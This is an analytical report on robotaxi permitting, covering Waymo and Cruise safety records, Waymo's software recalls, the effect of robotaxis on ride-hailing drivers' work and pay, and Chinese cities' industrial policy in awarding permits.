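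IIHS's later counts also suggest that Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo. Cruise had 38 police-reportable driverless crashes in 2023, and Waymo had 16. At Waymo's rate, Cruise would have needed to drive more than 20 million miles to have 38 crashes. Waymo drove 9 million miles all year, and Cruise stopped in October.

Waymo and Uber were a similar pair in Arizona in 2018. Both tested there with almost no state requirements, and one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian. One death is too few to establish a fatality rate, but federal investigators also found serious weaknesses in how Uber managed safety.

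In both states, companies under the same rules had very different safety records. California's early permits did not screen out Cruise, the more dangerous company, which received permission to charge for driverless rides before Waymo did. California suspended Cruise after the dragging in October 2023, and Cruise never returned to driverless taxi service. Its removal made the robotaxis left on San Francisco's streets safer on average. This is the best evidence that permits improved safety, and the improvement came from withdrawing a permit rather than from any condition a company had to meet before launch.

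### What made Waymo change its cars

A company might change its cars because a regulator orders it to, outsiders expose a fault, or its own staff find one. Waymo's software recalls since late 2025 include examples of all three. In a software recall, the company formally notifies NHTSA that a fault affects safety, and it usually fixes the fault with an update. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explains that Waymo can install updates without waiting for customers to bring in their cars, because it owns its whole fleet.

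| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | passing stopped school buses | over 3,000 | television footage, then a federal investigation |
| April 2026 | driving into a flooded road | 3,791 | Waymo's own limits, the same day |
| June 2026 | entering freeway construction zones | thousands | several incidents on the road |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | driving in closed freeway lanes, and errors where people direct traffic | 3,871 | California's freeway ban |

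Outsiders exposed the school-bus fault. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to Michigan Public (2025). Austin's school district then documented 19 cases. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes the repair, which the company installed between 5 and 17 November. The old software could prioritize moving out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. This software rule was meant to keep robotaxis from blocking traffic, which cities often complain about, but it endangered children.

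The repair seems to have been incomplete. NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, and most of the incidents reported to it happened after the update, according to The Machine Record, an online registry of such cases. Some of these reports may reflect a larger fleet and more people watching for the problem. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a regulator who looked only at the injury rates above would have missed the fault.

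Waymo acted on flooding before regulators did. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that the company restricted driving near flood-prone fast roads the same day, and that its safety board decided on a recall four days later. No permit condition prompted the restriction, though federal law requires companies to report safety defects they find.

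The regulator's order did more for freeway safety than Waymo's own repair. Waymo recalled its cars in June for driving past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The cars did something similar in November. California then barred them from freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways in other states too.

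Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, which The Machine Record describes in *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a repair. The other covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the cars for it, according to one report. Police and fire crews often direct traffic this way at accidents, so the update should reduce one kind of interference with emergency work.

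The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger. Each recall covers most or all of the fleet, even if only a few cars showed the fault, and the fleet grew by almost 90% between September 2025 and May 2026, according to The Next Web. The order of events is more useful, because the freeway ban, the clearest case of a permit authority changing how Waymo operates, came after the cars had failed on public roads. Federal defect rules and outside observers contributed to several of the other changes, and both can prompt changes in Texas and Arizona as well as in California.

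### What small fleets revealed, and what took scale

A small trial can expose a very bad system quickly. Hello's robotaxi ran over two pedestrians in Zhuzhou in December 2025, weeks after its trial began. Even if its cars had driven 100,000 miles by then, which would be a lot for a new trial, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about a 3% chance of injuring a pedestrian over that distance. The crash was a strong warning about Hello, and the authorities had good reason to suspend its service in the city.

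It is weaker evidence about Chinese robotaxis in general. If thirty companies ran trials of that size and all drove as well as those human drivers, the chance that at least one of them injured a pedestrian would still be nearly two in three. People would hear about the trial with the injury and not about the other twenty-nine.

Cruise's high crash rate was also visible early. Ten cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover Cruise's 750,000 miles in a year and a half. A city with a small fleet cap could have spotted the difference between Cruise's and Waymo's crash rates if it had collected crash and mileage data from both companies in the same format.

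Finding the school-bus fault probably wouldn't have required thousands of cars either. Waymo drove about 20 million miles in Austin in the 18 months to June 2026, or a little over a million a month. If the district's 19 cases took about three months to build up, that is roughly one for every 180,000 miles. At that rate, ten cars would have passed a stopped bus about three times a year, but someone would have had to be looking for such cases to notice the fault.

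Flooded high-speed roads are much rarer. Ten cars could drive for years in a dry city without encountering one, while a fleet of thousands spread over several states will encounter one in most storm seasons. Expanding the fleet is therefore one way to find faults in how the cars handle rare conditions. A company could also find the flooded-road fault on a test track with a water tank, if its engineers thought to test for it.

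The stall in San Francisco needed both a large fleet and an unusual event. Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock during widespread power cuts on 20 December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. A power cut turns off many traffic lights at once, so many cars may need remote help at the same time, and a shortage of assistants is a plausible cause. If every car needed one minute of help at a dark junction and each assistant looked after 30 cars, the last car in the queue would wait about half an hour, whether the fleet had 30 cars or 900. But 30 stalled cars would obstruct only a few streets, while 900 would obstruct many of the main junctions and leave buses and ambulances fewer ways around.

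A small fleet could therefore have shown how long one car waits at a dark traffic light, but not how hundreds of cars waiting at once would affect a city. Waymo had already passed through all of California's permit stages, and none had prevented the stall. Regulators later questioned Waymo about major disruptions before approving its 2026 expansion. Wuhan's outage came three months after San Francisco's, in a fleet that had also been running for years.

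Some faults depend more on where the cars drive than on how many there are. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company still has too few freeway miles for a separate result. Its cars began entering closed freeway lanes after it had built one of the best records in the industry elsewhere. More cars on the same city streets would not have revealed the problem, but a small freeway fleet might have, if Waymo had sent it through enough construction zones before opening the route to passengers.

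## Did slower rollout protect drivers' jobs?

Slower rollout has probably preserved some work for human drivers, but not much in most places, because robotaxis still provide a small share of rides. In two cities where robotaxis have grown quickly, drivers' pay has risen in San Francisco and apparently fallen in Los Angeles. No place that held robotaxis back to protect drivers appears to have paid for a plan to help those drivers move into other work.

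### Who could lose work

China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, according to official data in Reuters' *China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace*. Many had turned to driving because other work became scarce. Liu Yi, a 36-year-old in Wuhan, started driving part-time in 2024 when construction slowed. Economists told Reuters that the government could slow the rollout of robotaxis because ride-hailing is a last resort for people who need work.

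The same figures suggest that these drivers faced more competition from new drivers than from robotaxis. In two years, 2.6 million more people registered to drive, while Baidu had about 500 robotaxis in Wuhan and Pony.ai had 300 in total. Not everyone who registers drives full-time, but even a small fraction of the newcomers would have taken far more rides than the robotaxis did.

American figures are less clear, because app drivers are self-employed and many use both Uber and Lyft. According to Quartz, millions of drivers rely on the two apps for income. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* that robotaxis had less than 1% of the national ride-hailing market in 2025, and that Goldman Sachs expects about 8% by 2030. The risk to drivers is concentrated in the few cities where robotaxi fleets are already large.

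### How many rides robotaxis have taken

The robotaxis' share of trips is roughly the number of cars times the trips each makes in a day, divided by all trips that day. Bloomberg's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) reports more than 500 robotaxis and an estimated 24,000 cab drivers in Wuhan. If each robotaxi and each driver completed 20 trips a day, close to the average that WeRide later reported for its Chinese robotaxis, robotaxis would have made about 2% of their combined trips.

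The number of Waymo trips is firmer for San Francisco. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has at least 1,200 cars in the Bay Area and 900 in Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). That is about 24 rides per car a day.

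| | Wuhan, mid-2024 | San Francisco, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 500 | 1,200 |
| Trips per robotaxi per day | 20 (assumed) | 24 |
| Robotaxi trips per day | 10,000 | about 29,000 |
| Human-driven trips per day | 480,000 (assumed) | 170,000 (from 2016) |
| Robotaxi share | about 2% | about 15% |

The Wuhan estimate would rise to 4% if human drivers averaged only ten trips. It would fall if the count of 24,000 drivers leaves out some app drivers. Doubling the fleet to 1,000 cars, as Baidu planned, would have roughly doubled the share.

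The San Francisco estimate has a less reliable denominator. California State Assembly's *TNC Data Applications in San Francisco* (2025) gives the figure of 170,000 trips, which comes from a count of app-based rides in autumn 2016. That count covers only the city, while Waymo's Bay Area cars also serve places further south. If half of their rides were in the city, the share there would be about 8%. Newer totals are hard to trust. Lyft's annual reports for 2020 gave two figures for its completed trips in California that differed by 81%, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

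A separate estimate by the research firm YipitData supports the higher figure. It puts robotaxis' share of the value of ride-hailing bookings at 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, 2026). The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reported a YipitData figure of 27% for San Francisco. That number probably covered only the area Waymo served at the time, so the later, lower figure doesn't mean that Waymo has lost market share.

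Wuhan's drivers petitioned against robotaxis when the cars had about 2% of the city's rides. Price may have worried them more than the number of cars. Bloomberg found that, after a discount of almost 26 yuan, a 30-minute Baidu ride cost about 14 yuan, roughly a third of the price of a premium Didi ride. The brokerage Haitong International estimated that Baidu was losing almost $11,000 a year on each car in Wuhan. For 500 cars, that is almost $5.5 million a year, which a company of Baidu's size can afford for a long time.

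### What happened to drivers' pay

The best data on American drivers come from Gridwise, a company that tracks their earnings. It compares five cities with robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the rest of the country. Drivers in those cities completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in late 2025 than a year earlier, Quartz reports. Trips per hour fell about half as fast nationwide, so robotaxis can explain at most about half of the drop in the five cities. Gross hourly pay fell in three of the five while it rose nationally, according to Gridwise Analytics (2026).

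A later analysis, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, covers the two years to mid-2026 and reports better results for some drivers. In San Francisco, the typical passenger still paid $16.95 per ride, but the typical fee kept by the app company fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Drivers there earned 16% more per quarter. Uber and Lyft may have lowered their fees to keep drivers and passengers from leaving as Waymo grew.

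That 16% may make things look better for drivers than they are, because average earnings leave out anyone who has stopped driving. If some drivers quit, those who remain can earn more even if drivers' total earnings fall. Gridwise also warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in each city.

Drivers appear to have fared worse in Los Angeles than in San Francisco. Gridwise data show that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). YipitData estimates that robotaxis have the same share of bookings in both cities. But the app companies' percentage cut fell by 46% in San Francisco and by only 3% in Los Angeles. How Uber and Lyft respond may therefore matter as much to drivers as how many robotaxis a city allows.

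In Atlanta, a drivers' union reports lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025. The union has no hard data and relies on complaints and earnings screenshots that drivers share in a group chat, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). Passengers there can book a Waymo through Uber's app, so Uber drivers rely for work on a company that also assigns rides to robotaxis.

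Pay per driver also doesn't measure how much work drivers have lost. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter of 2026. At two rides an hour, those rides would have been full-time work for about 3,900 drivers. The true loss is smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

### Minneapolis and the paid monitor

In September 2026, four Minneapolis council members proposed that every robotaxi carry a licensed driver as a "human monitor", who would sit in the driver's seat within reach of the steering and brakes. The company would have to pay the monitor at least the minimum wage and get a licence from the city.

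Supporters said they wanted to save thousands of ride-hailing jobs. Robin Wonsley, who co-authored the proposal, also raised safety, pointing to Waymo cars that had blocked emergency crews and passed stopped school buses. At a public hearing, drivers described what they would lose. One told the council that driving paid for his family's rent and groceries, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026).

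Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban", and a rough calculation supports that description. If a monitor cost $15 an hour and the car worked 20 hours a day, giving 24 rides, wages would come to $300 a day, or $12.50 a ride. That is almost three-quarters of the $16.95 that a typical San Francisco passenger pays for an ordinary app ride, and the company would still have to pay for the car, its sensors and its remote staff.

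If companies accepted the rule, each robotaxi would create three or four full-time jobs at a low wage. But they would more likely stay away, and the rule would then protect drivers by keeping robotaxis out. A rule written only for safety would normally specify the record a company needs before it can remove the monitor. Published accounts of the ordinance mention no such condition, though Wonsley said the October 2027 start date would give the council time to adjust the rules.

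The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey announced a veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Frey considered the ordinance a back-door ban and asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety" instead. On 15 October the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine it needed (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*).

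Neither the ordinance nor the veto has changed any driver's income yet. Waymo had fewer than ten cars in the area in November 2025, all with people at the wheel, and it still carries no passengers there. Minnesota has no law on driverless cars, and officials disagree about whether that makes them legal. State senator Scott Dibble, who is drafting a statewide law, believes they can't operate under current law.

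### New York, Boston and India

New York State has kept out commercial robotaxis. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial pilots outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later. The withdrawal mainly protected drivers in the rest of the state, since the plan would not have allowed robotaxis in the city. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's exclusion from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions.

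Unions elsewhere are seeking similar limits. In October 2026, Boston-area drivers' unions rallied against Waymo, and several groups warned a transportation committee about the economic and safety risks (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026). In California, branches of the Service Employees International Union have filed a formal complaint against Waymo with the CPUC, which held a first conference on the case in June (CPUC, *Reporters' Transcript*, 2026). The commission does not accept harm to taxi drivers as a reason to refuse an expansion, so the unions need other grounds or new rules.

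The Teamsters have concentrated on trucks. They backed two California bills that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless vehicles, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2023 and the other in 2024. In Minneapolis, too, the executive stopped a rule requiring a human aboard after legislators had passed it.

India's road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2017 and again in 2023 that the country would not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. A company cannot answer that objection with a better safety record, so it could only wait until the government changes its mind or India has enough other work.

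### The Chinese cases

China's 2024 freeze, which followed the Wuhan drivers' petition, is the main case in which officials seem to have slowed a fleet to protect jobs. Its effect on drivers was probably small. Baidu had planned to add about 500 cars in Wuhan that year. Even if each had replaced two drivers, the freeze would have delayed the loss of 1,000 of 24,000 jobs by only a few months.

Autonomous delivery vehicles may have met the same resistance. An industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, had limited its use of them because of government pressure to protect couriers. This is one person's account, and Meituan could also have had commercial reasons to go slowly.

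Shenzhen's revised rules alarmed people online in mid-2026, partly because of concern for ride-hailing drivers' jobs, according to Coinlive. A representative of the local industry association listed infrastructure and safety assessments as the conditions for any wider opening, but not drivers' incomes.

### The case against protecting drivers this way

Keeping robotaxis out also hurts people who have trouble getting rides. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident of Minneapolis, told the council that drivers sometimes cancel on him suddenly and that blind people with service animals struggle to get rides. A robotaxi has no driver who can refuse a guide dog. Salisbury added that disabled people without reliable transport miss out on jobs too.

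A robotaxi also has no driver to help a passenger to the door. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), Leah Kaplan, who worked on a George Washington University study of robotaxis, says people easily forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing before". The study found that robotaxis may not replace all drivers soon. A ban serves passengers who will need human drivers for a long time, but not those who would be better off with a robotaxi today.

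Companies argue that delaying robotaxis leads to avoidable deaths as well as inconvenience, and Waymo's injury record gives it a reasonable basis for saying so about its own cars. Unions reply that the cars can't handle severe weather, road hazards and disrupted traffic. Waymo's trouble with floods and construction zones partly supports this, but its lower injury rate already includes any injuries from its cars' failures on ordinary city streets. The unions' argument about income is stronger, because drivers can lose work even if the cars are perfectly safe.

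### Who gains from a quota

New York's taxi medallions show that a limit meant to help drivers can end up helping someone else. The city has restricted the number of medallions, the licences fixed to yellow cabs, since 1937. Passengers wanted more taxis than the city allowed, so medallions became valuable. Prices reached $1 million in 2011 and peaked in 2014.

Most of that value went to whoever owned a medallion when its price rose. Drivers without one had to pay an owner to lease a cab. Drivers who borrowed heavily to buy one near the peak did worst. Uber and Lyft added tens of thousands of cars outside the quota, and by 2018 many medallions were selling for less than $200,000. In 2021 the city agreed to back reduced loans for indebted owners.

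In August 2018 New York also stopped issuing most new licences for app-based cars. This helped people who already had a licensed car, because they faced fewer new competitors. Newcomers often had to rent a car from someone with a licence, much as earlier drivers had leased medallions. A separate minimum-pay rule that began in early 2019 helped drivers who rented more directly. In response, Uber and Lyft limited when some drivers could log in.

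A fleet cap on robotaxis would differ in that it limits the number of robotaxis but not the number of human drivers. If the cap keeps fares and earnings up, more people will sign up to drive and share the same rides until earnings fall again. China's 2.6 million new drivers show how fast this can happen. A robotaxi cap can preserve the number of driving jobs, but it will not preserve current drivers' pay for long unless the city also limits new drivers.

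The robotaxi companies that already hold permits would gain too. Haitong estimated that a cheaper car could earn Baidu nearly $16,000 a year in Wuhan. At that rate, a fleet capped at 1,000 cars would earn about $16 million a year, and the cap would keep out competitors that could drive prices down. If the city auctioned the permits and gave the $16 million to its 24,000 cab drivers, each would get about $670 a year. An ordinary ride-hailing car earned about $15,000 a year for its driver and platform together, so the payment would be far too small to replace a lost job.

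### Delay compared with paying drivers

Delay gives drivers time, and how much that helps depends on how many would have left anyway. Robotaxis have taken roughly 15% of San Francisco's market in the three years since California approved Waymo's paid service, or about five percentage points a year. If more than one driver in twenty quits each year and the apps recruit fewer replacements, the human workforce could shrink at that pace without forcing anyone out. Faster growth would force people out, and so would the same growth in a place like Wuhan, where people take up driving because they can't find other work.

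But a permit freeze delays robotaxis only while it lasts, whereas a levy would keep raising money as robotaxis grow. Atlanta's drivers' union has proposed a fee of $0.50 to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for job training and other help. That is 3 to 6% of a $17 fare, which would hardly slow Waymo's expansion.

The fee would raise little in Atlanta for now. Waymo had driven about 5.4 million miles there by August 2026. If every mile carried passengers and rides averaged 4.25 miles, the same as in California, the fee would have raised $0.6 million to $1.3 million in 14 months. That is enough to retrain about 130 to 250 drivers at $5,000 each. In California, the fee would raise $9 million to $18 million a year at September's ride volume.

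Retraining helps only if there are jobs to train for. The robotaxi industry offers some, and former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*). But there will be far fewer robotaxi jobs than driving jobs. Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars about 162,000 times in the third quarter of 2026. If each time took ten minutes, that is full-time work for about 52 people, compared with the 3,900 who could have driven the same passengers. Waymo needs more assistants than that to cover busy periods, and other staff to run its depots, but not thousands more for a fleet of this size.

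Direct compensation would suit older drivers, such as the 63-year-old among the Wuhan drivers who spoke to Reuters, better than a training course. But compensation is hard to administer, because an app driver may work five hours a week or sixty, and a city would have to decide how much of a fall in income to attribute to robotaxis. The Gridwise figures aren't enough to work that out even for a whole city.

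### Was the time used?

China's debate about helping workers has advanced since the 2024 freeze, but not because of any plan tied to the freeze. In 2025 an official proposed combining retraining, wage subsidies and tax incentives with possible limits on automation in some jobs. Liu Qingfeng, founder of the technology company iFlytek, called for special unemployment insurance for people who lose work to AI. Scanlon reports that in January 2026 the labour ministry announced it would publish a policy on AI and employment. By then Baidu had been getting permits again for about a year.

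Chinese courts have gone further for ordinary employees. In 2025 a court ruled that a company can't dismiss someone simply because AI can do the job, and must first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the person or find them another position. Beijing's labour bureau published the ruling as a model for similar disputes. The ruling probably does little for ride-hailing drivers, since most are gig workers without an employment contract, and an app company can send them fewer rides without dismissing them.

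American cities are mostly still studying the question. Minneapolis council members voted on the ordinance before a staff report on safety and possible job losses, which they were expecting in October. In the same week as the failed override, St. Paul's council told its planning commission to study driverless cars and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Waymo has not yet opened to passengers in either city, so both could still set up a levy or training fund before local drivers lose rides to it.

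## Did permits serve industrial policy?

A permit serves industrial policy when officials use it to build up home companies, local supply chains or a city's standing. Chinese cities clearly had this purpose, since they published growth targets alongside their caps. It is less clear that they held back outside companies, because home companies often got the first permits but outsiders usually followed within months. The United States excluded Chinese companies completely, and its officials cite rivalry with China as a reason to loosen limits on American ones.

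### Shenzhen's and Shanghai's targets

Shenzhen's 2022–2025 plan for building a driverless-vehicle industry aimed to have more than 1,000 driverless vehicles on the city's roads by the end of 2025. An interim goal, called "Double 100", was to have over 100 driverless cabs and 100 driverless buses running by the end of 2023, according to the Shenzhen Government.

Shenzhen probably met the larger target, but mostly with vehicles that carry no passengers. In June 2025, SMM's *Shenzhen leads the country in the operational scale of driverless vehicles* (2025) counted nearly 300 "functional" vehicles, which deliver goods or clean streets. By the end of November, 519 delivery vehicles and 393 cleaning vehicles were operating, according to GMT8 Press' *Shenzhen's functional autonomous vehicle ecosystem is accelerating, with 1218 vehicles already deployed* (2025). Fewer than 100 robotaxis and buses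 would have brought the total past 1,000. The delivery fleet kept growing after the deadline, reaching 837 by July 2026, according to 张's *Shenzhen : le déploiement des véhicules autonomes de livraison* (2026).

Shenzhen's delivery vehicles were not very busy. They drove 240,000 kilometres in November 2025, or about 15 kilometres a day each. Some may have started only that month, and local deliveries are short, which could partly explain the low average. But a target based on the number of vehicles gives a city a reason to put them on the road even if they are little used.

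The same counts do not list robotaxis, so they can't show whether Shenzhen met the "Double 100" goal. Robotaxis alone almost certainly did not reach 1,000 in the city, because Pony.ai had only 1,159 across all its cities in early 2026.

Shanghai's January 2026 plan sets goals for 2027. Besides the targets of 6 million passengers and 2,000 square kilometres of testing area, Level 4 vehicles are to move over 800,000 standard containers of cargo a year, and carmakers are to begin mass-producing such vehicles (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai aims for global leadership in autonomous driving* (2026)).

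Some of these goals were easy to meet. The plan calls for more than 5,000 kilometres of open roads, and Shanghai already had 5,239 at the end of 2025. Those roads covered about a third of the city, or roughly 2,100 square kilometres, so Shanghai had probably met the area target too. The passenger target is much harder. At 18 orders a day per vehicle, with one passenger each, Shanghai would need about 900 robotaxis to carry 6 million people in a year, nearly five times the 192 vehicles licensed for demonstration operation in 2025. Driverless buses could carry some of those passengers.

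The city's economy, transport and police departments issued this plan jointly, and they also wrote Shanghai's 2021 testing rules. The officials who decide whether a company is ready therefore also have a target to meet. This doesn't prove they will lower their standards, but a jump in licences in late 2027 without any new safety results would be a bad sign.

### From Made in China 2025 to roadside equipment

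The national government named autonomous driving as a key technology in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, according to The Wire China. Caixin Global's *On Beijing’s Bumper, Shanghai Allows Driverless Road Tests* (2018) reported that in early 2018 policymakers were calling it a core area to promote but still had no clear regulatory framework. Companies had been testing in a legal grey zone. In July 2017, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had ridden along Beijing's Fifth Ring Road in a car that was driving itself.

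In July 2024 five ministries chose 20 cities or groups of cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Wuhan, for pilots of "vehicle-road-cloud integration". In these pilots, roadside sensors and transmitters share data with cars and a city control platform. Beijing had already equipped much of its zone this way. The equipment may help cars see around corners, but Waymo's record shows that a robotaxi can drive well without it. The benefit to industry is more certain, because every equipped junction means orders for makers of cameras, radios and chips.

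A five-year plan from September 2026 aims to make China one of the world's automotive powerhouses by 2030 and treats connected electric vehicles as a key direction, according to Global Times. The newspaper says cities are building autonomous driving around their local industries.

These plans explain why cities wanted robotaxis, but not how many each city allowed or which companies it chose. The ministries also stopped permits twice, so national ambition did not always make permitting faster. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by The Wire China, expects the tension between central ambition and local caution to continue.

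### Who got the first permits?

| City | Date | Permit | Recipients | Based in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | March 2018 | road tests | SAIC, NIO | both |
| Chongqing | 2018 | road tests | Changan, Baidu, FAW, Dongfeng, GAC, Geely, Foton | Changan |
| Shenzhen | May 2018 | road tests | Tencent | Tencent |
| Shanghai | September 2019 | robotaxi pilot | SAIC, BMW, Didi | SAIC |
| Shanghai | July 2024 | driverless demonstration | SAIC, Baidu, AutoX, Pony.ai | SAIC |

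Shanghai issued China's first two licences to two local companies, the state-owned carmaker SAIC and the electric-car company NIO (TechNode (2018)). The city published its testing rules on the same day, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025), so officials must have chosen the two companies before the rules came out. Chongqing was more open. The recipients of its first seven licences included the local carmaker Changan, but also Baidu and carmakers from several other regions, Gasgoo reported.

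Permits could also have gone first to the companies with the most test mileage, which would be a sensible way to choose. This explains little about March 2018, when few companies could have built up a lawful record on Chinese public roads. It fits July 2024 much better. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Four companies secure license for driverless vehicles at WAIC* (2024), Pony.ai already had driverless licences in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen when Shanghai approved it. Baidu had been running empty cars for two years. It is less clear whether SAIC had a comparable record.

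Companies also tend to apply first in the city where their engineers work, so even a city that treated all applicants equally would give many of its first permits to local companies. Distinguishing this from favouritism would require a list of all applications, including the rejected ones.

Later rounds in Shanghai included many outsiders. By August 2025, 22 companies were running 364 vehicles in Lin-gang, a development area in the city's south-east, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai expands driverless taxi service* (2025) reports.

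A city can also pursue industrial policy by attracting an outside company. Guangzhou "courted" Pony.ai in 2019 by letting the company carry its own employees, according to TechNode (2019), while Changsha was preparing for 100 Baidu taxis. Wuhan is home to Dongfeng, a large state-owned carmaker, but still let Baidu build its largest fleet there. Arizona made Uber a similar offer in 2016 by advertising that it required no special permits.

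Permit ceremonies suggest that prestige mattered. Shanghai awarded permits during its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in both July 2024 and July 2025. In June 2023, Shenzhen's Pingshan district gave Baidu and a local partner permission for a robotaxi service at an industry forum it was hosting. Officials may have finished their safety checks earlier and saved the announcement for an audience. But if companies had to wait for the event to receive their permits, publicity determined the timing.

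### Taxi partners in Shanghai and Shenzhen

Unlike other Chinese cities, Shanghai requires robotaxi companies to work with a traditional taxi operator, according to China Daily's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). Pony.ai works with the taxi arm of Jin Jiang, a state-owned Shanghai group. Baidu works with Dazhong, and SAIC's AI laboratory with Qiangsheng.

The requirement has a practical justification, since the taxi companies clean, charge and inspect the cars and have experience with accidents and complaints. Ge Lei, a manager at Dazhong's taxi arm, also described the arrangement as a chance for taxi operators to "make a transition by minimizing risks". The requirement is industrial policy for an old industry, because an outside company with good software can't enter Shanghai alone. The local taxi companies therefore have something to sell even if robotaxis eventually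 replace most of their drivers. The drivers get nothing from the rule unless the companies share the gains, much as New York's medallions mainly benefited their owners.

Having a partner did not guarantee a large fleet. Dazhong and Baidu's driverless service in the Jinqiao area opened in August 2025 with five cars, running on weekdays from 9 am to 6 pm. Shi Deming, deputy general manager of Jin Jiang's taxi arm, said Pony.ai's cars nearby were running close to full capacity, so more cars would probably have found passengers.

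In Shenzhen, Pony.ai works with Xihu, a local taxi company. They announced their partnership in June 2025 and later launched a first batch of cars, according to SMM's *Ponyai Xihu Corporation co launch first pilot program for 7th gen Robotaxi*. If China Daily is right that only Shanghai requires a taxi partner, the partnership was a business decision. The Wire China reports that robotaxi companies want partners who will help pay for the cars, because both Pony.ai and WeRide were still losing money. The Pingshan permission of 2023 also went to two companies, Baidu and Pengcheng Electric, which may show a local preference for such arrangements even where no rule requires them.

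### Newcomers and foreign companies

XPeng's progress in Guangzhou looks fast for a newcomer. In early 2026 the company was still preparing to test its robotaxis on public roads. By August it had completed more than 2,000 internal tests, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026), and in October it received a licence for the whole city. The licence allows it to charge passengers, as China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) explains. If each test covered 20 kilometres, the 2,000 tests would total 40,000 kilometres, while Pony.ai advertises 60 million. Yet Pony.ai, which began carrying passengers in Guangzhou in December 2018, could not connect its two zones there until April 2026.

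This is the best evidence of favouritism towards a local carmaker, but it has gaps. XPeng may have driven much further in testing than the August figure suggests. Pony.ai also has its main Chinese offices in Guangzhou, so the city was not choosing a local company over an outsider. And standards may have loosened for everyone by 2026, after other companies had been driving for years.

Chinese cities admitted foreign carmakers early. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission gave BMW two test licences in spring 2018, within three months of licensing SAIC and NIO (SHINE, *BMW licensed for autonomous driving*). BMW Group reported nearly 30,000 kilometres of road tests in China by then. Daimler got a licence in Beijing that July (Taylor 2018, *Mercedes-Benz gets Beijing self-driving license*). Two Beijing-based Chinese start-ups, Momenta and TuSimple, did not get theirs in Shanghai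 until October (Zhang 2018, *TuSimple Is First to Get China's Nod to Road Test Driverless Trucks*). Mileage may explain why BMW came before them, but being Chinese was evidently not enough to get a company licensed ahead of foreign ones.

These foreign companies were already making cars in China with local partners. Beijing licensed Daimler, whose partner BAIC is based there. In October 2026 a Volkswagen joint venture received a Level 3 test licence in Hefei, where its partner JAC is based. Admitting such companies helps local suppliers, so it is compatible with industrial policy.

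Tesla also builds cars in China, but its driving software took much longer to roll out. In February 2025 the company released a version that could steer through city streets under a driver's supervision, but it soon suspended the rollout to wait for approval. It did not announce an upgrade with city driving until 4 December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). In the meantime, BYD and brands backed by Huawei had added similar functions to many models. Tesla's Chinese sales fell 15% in the first ten months of 2026, while overall electric car sales fell 4.7%, though the missing software is only one possible reason.

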